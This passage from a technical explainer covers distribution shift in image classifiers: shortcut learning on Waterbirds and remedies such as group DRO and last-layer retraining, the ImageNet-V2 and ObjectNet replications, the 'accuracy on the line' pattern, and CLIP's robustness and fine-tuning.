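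The background rule is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%, and wrong on all 240 exceptions. It would also score about 95% on a validation set split off at random. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this by putting half of each kind of bird on each background in the validation and test sets, where the rule scores 50%. They also report worst-group accuracy, which *HSFM* (2026) defines for a classifier f as the lowest of its accuracies on the separate groups g:

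WGA(f) = min over g of Acc_g(f)

A classifier that uses only the background scores 0% on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet's labelled web photographs, in the usual way, by minimising the average loss. It classified every training image correctly, including all 240 birds shown against the wrong background. On test images it scored 97.3% on average, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, but only 60.0% on the worst group. The network had therefore learned something about the birds themselves, but the wrong background still led it to misclassify 40% of the images in that group.

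### Why the easy cue comes first

Training adjusts parameters in proportion to the gradient, the slope of the loss. The usual loss for one image is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. With two classes, the strength with which an image pushes the network's score is then

push = 1 − p

When the network gives both labels 50%, every image gives it a push of 0.5. Once p reaches 0.99, the push is 0.01, so images the network already labels confidently and correctly hardly affect further training.

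Suppose a network starts with features that respond ten times as strongly to the background as to the shape of the bird. The weight on the bird's shape then grows only a tenth as fast, and each unit of that weight changes the score only a tenth as much. At the start of training on Waterbirds, the background's contribution to the score would grow about 90 times as fast as the bird's. (Without the 240 exceptions, which push the background weight the other way, it would be 100 times.)

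The background weight stops growing when the network assigns 95% probability to the label that usually goes with the background. At that point, the 4,555 ordinary images push the weight up with 0.05 each, or 228 in total, and the 240 exceptions push it down with 0.95 each, also 228. Both groups still push the network towards using the bird's shape, but their combined push has fallen from about 2,400 to 456, and half of it comes from the exceptions, which are only 5% of the images.

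A large network can classify those 240 images correctly without learning what a waterbird looks like. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, enough to memorise each exception by some accidental detail. As p approaches 1 for the exceptions, their contribution to the gradient also approaches zero. The network then has perfect training accuracy and almost no gradient from which to learn about birds.

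These stages overlap in real training, but the measurements by Sagawa and colleagues fit this order. After one pass through the training images, their network classified 86.2% of them correctly on average, but only 7.1% of the worst group. After 300 passes, it classified all the training images correctly, but only 60.0% of new images from the worst group. The 7.1% may also be partly due to the rarity of waterbirds, which appear in fewer than a quarter of the training images. A network that favours the more common label will fail on waterbirds in a forest.

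### Experiments on simplicity bias

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested how strong the preference for simple cues is. In its artificial data, a cue is simpler if a classifier needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes with it. If one class lies to the right of zero and the other to the left, one piece is enough. If the classes alternate in five slabs along a line, the classifier needs four.

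They also made images by stacking a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard networks, including ResNet-50, reached 100% accuracy by using the digit alone. Shuffling the photographs had no effect on the networks' answers, but shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The photographs weren't too hard to classify, since one of the four networks told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

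Networks relied on the simple cue even when harder cues were more accurate. In one artificial dataset, the simple cue predicted the label with 95% accuracy, and each of many harder cues predicted it with 100%. Fully connected networks scored about 95% and did not use any of the harder cues, though the same networks reached 100% when the researchers removed the simple one. Shah and colleagues proved that training a network with one hidden layer leaves its weights on a three-slab cue close to their random starting values. Averaging the outputs of several networks did not fix the problem, because every network relied on the same cue.

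Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) caution in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that these experiments used partly artificial images, because nobody has a general and rigorous definition of a feature. They give a definition and a proof, but only for networks with one hidden layer, which are much simpler than ResNet-50.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* describes two conditions for a shortcut that also apply to natural photographs. The data must contain a misleading cue, and the learning method must allow the network to use it. The usual loss allows this because it doesn't require a network to combine one sufficient feature with others. For example, standard networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Larger collections don't remove the misleading cue, because cows stand on grass in them too. But network design can remove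 some shortcuts. A convolutional network could not have sorted the stars and moons by position, as the fully connected one did.

### Whether the network learned the birds

If ordinary training left a network with no knowledge of birds, repairing it would mean starting again. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by training ResNet-50 on several versions of Waterbirds and testing each network on two sets of pictures, one with natural backgrounds and one with the same birds on plain grey. The worst-group accuracies, in percent, were:

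| Training images | Natural backgrounds | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of birds on their usual background | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% on their usual background | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% on their usual background | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| All birds on grey | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network trained without any birds on the wrong background scored 38.4% when the background could mislead it and 94.0% when it could not. It had the features needed to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background. For the network trained only on grey, backgrounds had never predicted a label, yet its score still fell to 75.2% on natural ones, so some of the damage comes from unfamiliar clutter rather than a learned shortcut.

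This seems to contradict Shah and colleagues because the two groups measured different things. Shah's group looked at the networks' final answers on the stacked images. Kirichenko and colleagues made similar images and fitted a simple classifier to the network's internal features to look for information about the harder half. When the digit predicted the label 95% or 99% of the time, they could recover the harder half with high accuracy. When the digit was stacked above cars and trucks and predicted the label perfectly, they could not fully recover it. So a network can fail to learn the harder cue, but this seems to require a very easy cue that always predicts the label.

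Pretraining also matters. ImageNet contains many photographs of birds, so ResNet-50 probably had useful bird features before it was trained on Waterbirds. Experiments on the stacked images gave similar results without pretraining, but a network for radar or X-ray images may not start with features that suit its task.

### Minimising the largest group loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which the 56 waterbirds on land contribute very little. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

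min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

θ stands for the network's parameters and L_g for the average loss on group g. Sagawa and colleagues solve this by giving each group a weight q_g and alternating two steps. The program first multiplies each weight by exp(ηL_g), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then adjusts θ to reduce the weighted sum of the losses. Suppose four groups start with equal weights, three have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 2. With a deliberately large η of 0.5, the weight of the high-loss group rises from 25% to 46% in one round.

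With standard settings, this method reached only 76.9% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, because the network could still memorise every training image. When every group's loss is close to zero, so is the largest, and the method has almost nothing left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a strong penalty on large parameters, which prevents a perfect fit, and worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6%. The same penalty cut ordinary training's worst-group accuracy to 21.3%, because a network that can't fit every image misclassifies the rare group first. They then added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the size of the group and C is a constant. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land, and it raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%.

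After a wider search over settings, group DRO scored 91.4%, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training. Drawing each group equally often, a much simpler method, scored 88.0%, so balancing alone provides most of the gain. But balancing may not be enough in general. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), a network can do worse on one group simply because that group is harder for it to learn, even when the groups are the same size and there is no obvious shortcut.

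Group DRO lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5%. The background, like the hospital in the X-ray studies, is useful evidence as long as the mix of animals and backgrounds stays the same. Accepting the lower average is therefore worthwhile only if that mix may change or if errors on the rare group matter more than other errors.

The method also needs a group label for every training image, so somebody must already suspect that the background matters. An inexact guess can still help. In a collection of celebrity faces, where hair colour is correlated with gender, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender labels with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

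### Retraining only the last layer

If the network has already learned the birds, changing how it weights its features may be enough. A network like ResNet-50 turns an image x into a list of features φ(x), and its last layer combines them into a score:

score(x) = w · φ(x) + b

Kirichenko and colleagues train the whole network as usual, discard w and b, and fit new values on a small set with equal numbers from all four groups. The rest of the network stays fixed, so this refitting is logistic regression and takes minutes. They add a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and average the results from ten random balanced subsets.

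Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above group DRO, and average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The balanced images came from the validation set, which has about 1,200 pictures, including some 600 exceptions. The training set has only 240 exceptions, so part of the improvement may come from additional data. Kirichenko and colleagues found that refitting the last layer on the original training images worked significantly worse than using held-out ones. A plausible reason is that the network had memorised the training images.

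A new last layer can't supply features that the network lacks. The same researchers tried to make an ImageNet network rely less on texture by retraining its last layer on photographs with altered textures. When shape and texture conflicted, the share of decisions based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the altered photographs raised it to 81.4%. Retraining the last layer might help a camera-trap network ignore the vegetation at a new site, but for the same reason it would help less with recognizing a bobcat in a pose that the network has never seen.

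### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a method in 2019 that does not need anyone to name the misleading cue. It needs training data from several environments, such as camera sites or hospitals, and a record of which image came from which. The method looks for features Φ on which one and the same final classifier β is the best choice in every environment:

min over Φ, β of the average of R_e(Φ, β), provided that β minimises R_e(Φ, ·) in every environment e

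R_e is the average loss in environment e. Suppose the background matches the bird 95% of the time in one park and 80% in another. The best weight for the background is then ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 in the first park and ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 in the second. No single weight is best in both, so the condition excludes the background, while the shape of the bird can have the same weight everywhere. If the match were 95% in both parks, the method could not distinguish the background from the bird.

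The exact condition is hard to enforce, so the practical version adds a penalty, λ‖∇_β R_e‖², to each environment's loss. The penalty is zero when no small change to β would lower that loss.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a model with two kinds of features. Some relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while the others, the changing features, relate to it differently in each. If the image is a linear function of these features, invariant risk minimization succeeds only when there are more environments than changing features. Otherwise its solution uses changing features, and a classifier that uses only those can have a lower training loss than the correct one. A background may take hundreds of changing features to describe, so ten camera sites are far too few.

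Their result for non-linear functions is worse. There is always a classifier that behaves almost exactly like the correct one on the training environments and gets a nearly perfect value under the penalised objective. In environments that are different enough, it acts like an ordinarily trained network, and its accuracy is close to zero if the misleading correlations reverse. The theorem doesn't show that training will find this classifier, but the objective barely penalises it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, add that the practical version can miss the right features even in very simple problems and do worse than ordinary training. They also found it extremely sensitive to which samples it receives.

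### How much each method must know

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts methods by whether they need group labels for the training images, only for the validation images, or not at all. *Just Train Twice* (2021) needs them only for the validation images. It trains one network, finds the training images that network gets wrong, and trains a second network with more weight on those images. On Waterbirds, the first network's mistakes should mostly be the 240 exceptions. The first network's training has to be limited, because a network that has memorised the exceptions no longer gets them wrong.

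Kirichenko and colleagues compare the results on Waterbirds, in percent:

| Method | Images that need group labels | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 74.9 | 98.1 |
| *Just Train Twice* | validation, for choosing settings | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 91.4 | 93.5 |
| New last layer | validation, for retraining and choosing settings | 92.9 | 94.2 |

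Ordinary training scored 60.0% and 63.7% in the earlier experiments and 74.9% here, so the training settings alone can change this score by about 15 points. A new method that beats a weak baseline by ten points may therefore be no better than ordinary training with well-chosen settings.

Recent methods try to work without group labels. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) uses the broader category that all the classes share, here "bird", to direct the network towards the bird in the picture. It reports a worst-group accuracy of 85.6% on the usual Waterbirds and 83.0% when every training bird is on its usual background. The second figure is more impressive because balancing and group DRO rely on training birds on unusual backgrounds, and that version has none.

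Two other recent studies show that worst-group accuracy depends on more than the number of images in each group. *Mind the Tail* (2026) examines how to choose a small subset of the training images. A random subset gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%, and one with a better mix of groups gave 63.7%. With the mix held fixed, choosing easy images gave 64.0% and choosing difficult ones gave 52.2%, which cancelled the benefit. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which species made up the rare group between training and testing. Most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. These methods protect against changes in the proportions of known groups, but the animals within a group can also look different at a new site.

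### Vision-language models

CLIP, a vision-language model, learns to match images with their captions. It can then classify a picture without further training by comparing it with the name of each class. The captioned images cover far more situations than Waterbirds does, but photographers also tend to photograph cows on grass.

*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested 18 versions of CLIP and found that a correct answer may depend on the background. In one example, the model identified a water ouzel, a bird that lives along streams, from the water around it. But not all errors come from the background. In another example, a model focused on a jaguar and still called it a cheetah. The paper therefore criticises an earlier benchmark, CounterAnimals, for dividing photographs into easy and hard sets by CLIP's own accuracy, since a photograph may be hard for reasons unrelated to its background.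 The paper's replacement, COVAR, starts with one picture per class and changes the background, viewpoint, size or position separately.

Larger models that answer questions about pictures can also report objects that aren't there. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes some of these errors to the background, which a model may rely on when the object is missing or unclear. The service made the opposite error with the cow on the beach, leaving out an animal that was present.

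*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports the highest of these recent Waterbirds results. It further trains vision-language models so that their features change little when the background does. Worst-group accuracy stayed above 90% without labels for the rare groups, even when every bird in the training set was on its usual background. On the standard version of Waterbirds, the method did slightly better than retraining the last layer with group labels. It also beat a comparison model that had the same amount of data, so extra data doesn't explain the whole gain.

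However, that method was designed to ignore backgrounds, which are the cue planted in Waterbirds. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) calls tasks of this kind contrived and offers a benchmark of misleading cues that arise outside them, including textures and objects that often appear together. A model that ignores water and forest might still recognise a tench by the angler holding it, since most of ImageNet's tench photographs show the fish in somebody's hands.

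## Collecting the ImageNet test set a second time

ImageNet, the source of those tench photographs, has been the standard collection for measuring image recognition since the early 2010s. Its usual version has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 held-out images that researchers use as a test set. Its makers gathered candidate pictures from search engines and photo sites such as Flickr, then paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to pick out those that showed the right class. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose label matches the network's first choice, and top-5 accuracy is the share whose label is among its first five choices. In 2012 a convolutional network called AlexNet cut the top-5 error to 15.3%, 10.8 points better than the next entry. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) credits that result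 with starting the modern wave of deep learning. By 2018 the best top-1 accuracy was 83%.

By then, researchers had compared networks on the same 50,000 images for years, and such reuse can spoil a validation set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* to find out whether this had happened. They tried to keep all conditions the same, whereas other researchers had changed the hospital or the terrain.

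### The old recipe and the new scores

Recht and colleagues searched Flickr as ImageNet's makers had done. They considered only pictures uploaded in a similar period, because cars and phones look different from one decade to the next. Mechanical Turk workers saw grids of 48 pictures with the definition of a class, and selected every picture that belonged to it. At least ten workers judged each picture, and its selection frequency is the share who selected it. The grids also contained some of the original test images, so the researchers could measure their selection frequencies too. For each class, they then drew ten new pictures whose selection frequencies were distributed like those of the originals. If 40% of the original goldfish pictures had selection frequencies between 60% and 80%, so did four of the ten new ones. After a manual check for wrong labels, they had 10,000 images, which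 researchers call ImageNet-V2.

Every model lost accuracy, typically 11 to 14 percentage points. These are some of the top-1 scores, in percent:

| Model | Old test set | New test set | Drop | Rank, old / new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 / 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 / 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 / 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43 / 44 |
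| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 / 64 |
| Fisher vectors, an older method | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 65 / 65 |

The best network's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% on the old test set to 90% on the new one, a drop equal to about five years of progress. But the order of the models hardly changed, so the old test set was still a good basis for choosing a network.

### Why reuse does not explain the drop

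Let A(S) be a model's accuracy on the old test images S, and A(D) its accuracy over an endless supply of pictures from the distribution D behind them. With S′ and D′ for the new collection, the drop has three parts:

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The first part is the effect of reusing the test set, and the second is dataset shift. The last is random sampling error, which with 10,000 new images is about one percentage point at most, at 95% confidence.

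One model's scores cannot separate reuse from shift, but the scores of many models can help. Later networks came out of more years of tuning on the same images, so they should have lost the most if reuse had inflated the scores. In the extreme case, the progress of the later years would have disappeared on the new images. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. Their models lie close to a straight line:

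new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

For each additional point scored on the old test set, models scored 1.11 points higher on the new one. The researchers repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images in ten classes, and found an increase of 1.69 points for each point on the old test set.

The error bound from the first section makes this less surprising. With 50,000 images, there is at most a 5% chance that any of a million models fixed in advance would have its accuracy overstated by more than 1.3 points. In practice, researchers see one score before they design the next network, which in theory can overstate accuracy by far more. Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why this did not happen. Researchers may in effect notice a new score only when it clearly beats the old record, which limits how much they learn about the test images. Or the networks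 people train may be too similar for reuse to give one an advantage over another. The data don't support one explanation over the other.

Reusing the old test set could still have raised every model's score on it by the same amount, since the ranking and the slope would look the same. Ruling this out would require images from exactly the old distribution, such as a random part of the original collection kept unused since 2012, and Recht and colleagues knew of no such set.

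### Noise in choosing the pictures

Recht and colleagues suspected that the new pictures were slightly harder. To test this, they drew two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates. With only pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, the average drop shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2. With the ten most often selected pictures in each class, the models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original images. The labels were correct in all three sets, so the filtering rule alone moved the scores by 14 points, about the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks that came after AlexNet.

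The main test set, however, did not match the original in selection frequency as intended, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed why in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Ten workers give only a rough measurement of how often people in general would select a picture. Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to matching fair coins to rigged ones that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will show ten heads and pass for rigged, but in its next ten flips it will probably show about five. The Flickr candidates were mostly worse than the original test images, which had already passed one selection, so a high score was more likely to be due to luck for a candidate than for an original image.

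In a simplified model of the procedure, the selection frequencies in the new test set follow a mixture of two distributions:

new set = n/(n + a + b) × original test set + (a + b)/(n + a + b) × raw candidates

Here n is the number of workers per picture, and a and b describe the spread of the candidates' true selection frequencies. With ten workers and a = b = 2, 71% of the new set resembles the original test set and 29% resembles the unfiltered candidates. Adding workers reduces the share that resembles the unfiltered candidates but never removes it.

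Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each picture again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas in the first experiment the new ones had scored two points higher. They then reweighted the new images to match the old ones and corrected for the noise that remains even with 40 workers. This reduced the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points (± 1.0) to 3.6 (± 1.5). The mechanism also appears in the original data, where selecting pictures using five workers' judgments instead of ten widened the drop from 12 points to 14.

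About 70% of the drop therefore comes from pictures that crowd workers recognise less easily. This is still dataset shift, but the original figure overstates how much networks lose on pictures of equal difficulty. The correction also lowers the slope of the line from 1.13 in this group's measurements to 1.01 (± 0.09). Later networks now improve about as much on the new images as on the old ones, which is still evidence against wear, but weaker than before. Wear could account for some of the remaining 3.6 points, as could differences between individual workers and changes over the years in what workers accept.

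Images that are harder for crowd workers are not necessarily harder for a careful person. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, cite an experiment in which people labelled the old and new test sets about equally well. If a careful person can name an object that a hurried worker misses, the less obvious images expose a weakness in the networks.

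### Household objects in unusual positions

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, changed the pictures on purpose. Photographs shared online tend to show a chair upright, from the front and in a living room, and a network can come to depend on these patterns. The researchers therefore paid nearly 6,000 workers to photograph objects in their own homes. A program randomly chose one of four rooms, one of 50 object rotations and one of three camera angles, and a box on the phone's screen showed the worker the position. Dietterich had recommended this kind of randomising after the trouble with the insects. The researchers kept 50,000 of 95,824 pictures. Many of the rejected ones were photographs of a screen, taken by workers who did not have the object.

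ObjectNet has 313 classes, of which 113 are also in ImageNet. On those 113, six networks from AlexNet to PNASNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's images. ResNet-152's accuracy on ObjectNet was 29%. In a preliminary test, seven people asked to say which objects were present scored about 95%.

Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to the room, rotation and viewpoint, which they varied. Averaged over the classes, accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between the best and worst rotations, and 15 between viewpoints. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers picked the best and worst conditions separately for each class. A class has about 160 pictures, or 40 per room, so by a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap of ten points or more between the best and worst of four rooms. The total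 drop does not depend on how the conditions were ranked.

Retraining provides a better argument. When the researchers refitted the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight ObjectNet pictures per class, its accuracy rose from 29% to 39%, and 64 pictures per class brought it only to 50%. On eleven other collections, eight pictures per class had typically raised accuracy by about 37 points. On Waterbirds, a new last layer had recovered most of the lost accuracy because the network already had the features it needed. ResNet-152 seems to have lacked the features needed to recognize a teapot lying on its side in a bathroom.

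Borji objected in *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) that ObjectNet's pictures show cluttered scenes, while networks trained on ImageNet learn mostly from pictures of single objects. The follow-up, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), adds boxes around the objects in the 18,574 pictures from the shared classes, so that networks can classify each object on its own. Clutter may explain part of the drop in accuracy, but Taori and colleagues report that a substantial part remained after Borji allowed for problems with the test set.

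### A line through the scores

The networks that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how general this pattern is by scoring more than 3,000 models on held-out images from their training distribution and on images from a new one. For ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a line through 219 models accounts for 99.6% of the variation in the new scores. For satellite images from later years, the figure is 98.4%. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, old methods such as nearest neighbours, the label-copying classifier from the first section, fall on the same line as modern networks. Longer training, more images from the old source or different settings move a model along the line but not off it.

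The lines are straightest on what statisticians call a probit scale. It replaces an accuracy with the point on the standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that would produce such a line. Each picture has a difficulty t and each classifier a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − t), where Φ is the area under the bell curve to the left of a value. If the difficulties also follow a bell curve, with mean m and variance v, then

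Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = (s − m)/√(v + 1)

If the new pictures are harder on average but equally varied, every model's score on the probit scale falls by the same constant. A constant of 0.33 fits ImageNet-V2 well. It predicts 73.2% for PNASNet, 67.4% for ResNet-152, 43.4% for AlexNet and 23.8% for Fisher vectors, all within about a point of the measured scores. The same constant lowers a score near 50% by more percentage points than a score near 83%. Any uniform increase in difficulty would therefore cause smaller drops for the better networks, so their smaller drops are not evidence that they cope better with the change. Recht and colleagues present this model of difficulty only as an illustration.

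Taori and colleagues use the line to separate robustness from general accuracy. A model's effective robustness is its height above the line:

ρ(f) = new accuracy of f − β(old accuracy of f)

where β is the new accuracy that the line gives for ordinary models with the same old accuracy. If a network scores 78% on the old test set and 70% on the new one, the formula from Recht and colleagues gives β = 1.11 × 78 − 20.2 = 66.4, so ρ is 3.6 points. A method can also raise ρ by making a network worse on the old images, so Taori and colleagues report relative robustness as well, which is the change in new accuracy that the method brings about. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples show why both are necessary. On neighbouring frames of a video, their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but they got 8.5 points fewer of the frames right than the same kind of network without that training.

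Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that most techniques for making networks robust did not raise their accuracy on natural photographs above the line. Resistance to artificial blur or noise at most weakly predicted robustness on these photographs. The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections, which gained only one or two points on ImageNet-V2 and similar sets. Size alone was not enough, since one network trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below the line.

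### Where the line fails

Miller and colleagues also prove that a line must appear in a simple case. Two classes form round clouds of points in a space with d dimensions, and the new distribution moves the clouds in a random direction. When d is large, that direction is nearly at right angles to the direction a linear classifier uses, so the move barely affects the classifier. Departures from the line shrink in proportion to 1/√d. The clouds can also move closer together or spread out, which sets the slope. With a slope of 0.7, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy falls from 2 to 1.4 on the probit scale, or to 91.9% accuracy.

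The proof requires the shift to be unrelated to the classifier. A shift that removes or reverses a shortcut does not meet this condition, because it changes a feature that some networks depend on and others do not. Two networks with the same accuracy on the original data can then have very different accuracies on the shifted data. Miller and colleagues found that networks with 95% accuracy on tumour slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital.

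The line also fit poorly for networks trained from scratch on camera-trap pictures, accounting for only 54% of the variation at new sites. For CIFAR-10 images with random noise added, it accounted for 44%. This rose to 93% when the researchers made the noise vary in the same directions as the images, which agrees with their theory.

Accuracy on old and new data can even move in opposite directions. On Waterbirds, group DRO lowered average accuracy but raised accuracy on birds against the wrong background. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data can have a similar effect if the images also contain many nuisance features, which are patterns irrelevant to the task. A plausible reason is that a network can fit a wrong label only by using such patterns. This reduces accuracy only slightly while the patterns stay the same, but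 much more once they change.

### Broader training data

CLIP, the vision-language model from the previous section, was the first to rise far above the ImageNet line. Its developers trained it on 400 million pictures with text from the web. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports its zero-shot accuracy, meaning its accuracy without any training on ImageNet's labelled images. The best version scored 76.2% on ImageNet. On seven collections with natural shifts, CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the new images. They lost about 6 points on ImageNet-V2, while most ImageNet networks lose 12. A CLIP model with 76.2% on ImageNet would therefore score about 70% on ImageNet-V2, compared with 64% for a model on the line.

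Models with higher effective robustness, meaning height above the line, did not always give more correct answers. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP had higher effective robustness than standard ImageNet models on all the natural shifts it covers, but no advantage in relative robustness on ImageNet-V2. On the benchmark's non-natural shifts, CLIP generally did no better than the standard models.

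CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once, and many people credited language for its robustness. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images, then trained one network on the images with this text, as CLIP learns, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. Both fell roughly on the usual ImageNet line, so the text alone had not made the difference. They also took 15 million varied web pictures, labelled them by searching the captions for class names, and discarded the rest of the text. A network trained on these pictures without any language model performed about as well as one trained like CLIP. The number of images could not be the cause either, since training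 on a random part of a collection gives a less accurate model on the same line, which left the variety of the pictures as the explanation. Captions matter indirectly, because they let developers use varied pictures that nobody has sorted into classes.

The comparison on ImageNet pictures used weak models, and the best CLIP-style network trained on those pictures scored only 31.5% on ImageNet. Language may help more at higher accuracy. But *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) agrees with Fang and colleagues that CLIP models are robust when trained on broad web collections and not when trained on ImageNet's pictures with captions.

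### Whether the new images were really new

Varied training data could help because the network learns to recognise a banana under any conditions, or simply because the data includes pictures like the ones in the test. In the second case there is no longer a shift, because the test distribution is part of the training distribution.

Exact copies of test pictures in CLIP's training data do not explain its robustness. CLIP's developers searched 35 test sets for pictures that were also in the training data and found a median overlap of 2.2%, which rarely changed the accuracy by more than 0.1 points. ObjectNet had no overlap, since its photographs are more recent than CLIP's training data. Close resemblance is harder to rule out. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) describes the most direct test, in which researchers removed every training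 picture that was more similar to the test pictures than ImageNet's own training images are, then trained new models on the rest. These models lost little accuracy and remained far more robust than ImageNet networks of equal accuracy.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but the remaining pictures may still have included, say, pencil drawings of other things, from which a network could learn what drawings look like. CLIP scored only 88% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where a simple classifier that works directly on the pixels does better. Its developers found almost nothing like those digits in its training data, and concluded that CLIP sidesteps dataset shift by training on so many pictures that few are new to it. That distinction hardly matters to somebody labelling holiday photographs, but it matters more to a hospital or an army whose images are rare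 on the web.

Broader pretraining did not always move models off the line in the experiments by Miller and colleagues either. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on satellite images were more accurate on both old and new images than networks trained from scratch, but stayed on the same line. On camera-trap pictures, the pretrained networks followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suspect that ImageNet supplied a variety of viewpoints that the camera-trap pictures lacked, and that this variety did not help with satellite images because they are all taken from directly above.

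### Losing robustness in fine-tuning

Developers usually want more accuracy on their own task than a zero-shot model provides, so they fine-tune it by training it further on labelled images of that task. CLIP's developers fitted a new final classifier to its features with ImageNet's training images. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points on ImageNet, to 85.4%, and also rose on ImageNet-V2. It fell by 3.8 points on ObjectNet and by 4.7 on a set of paintings, toys and other renditions, and the average over the seven shifts fell slightly. CLIP had lost most of its effective robustness. Its features had not changed, so the new classifier must have put more weight on those that work best for ImageNet's kind of photograph. *Interpreting CLIP* reports that models fine-tuned on ImageNet keep a significant part of their robustness, so the loss is not always this large.

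Wortsman and colleagues proposed a simple repair in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021). They keep the parameters θ₀ from before fine-tuning and average them with the parameters θ₁ from afterwards:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

With α = 0.5, a parameter that fine-tuning moved from 0.2 to 0.6 ends up at 0.4. If only the final classifier has changed, this is the same as averaging the outputs of the two models. Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy also stays high all the way from θ₀ to θ₁ when the whole network has changed. This was not obvious in advance, and it probably works because the second network started from the first. The result is a single network, so it takes no more computation to run. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), which applies the same averaging to text, describes the method as improving accuracy on images under shift without reducing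 it on the original task.

The developer still has to choose α, and can't know the best value for the new distribution without labelled images from it. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) tests the averaged model, with α at 0.5, as a teacher whose outputs guide another round of fine-tuning. This worked significantly better than ordinary fine-tuning, but less well than the paper's own method, especially on new distributions.

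### Newer models and old test sets

Miller and colleagues fitted their lines to models from 2021 and earlier, so the lines need new measurements before anyone applies them to the models of 2026. Effective robustness has also become harder to interpret. It compares a model with networks trained only on ImageNet, but for a model pretrained on billions of web pictures, neither the old test set nor the new one clearly represents the training distribution. ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet have both been public since 2019, so later training collections may include their pictures. Barbu and colleagues expected this and gave every ObjectNet picture a red border one pixel wide so that developers can find the copies.

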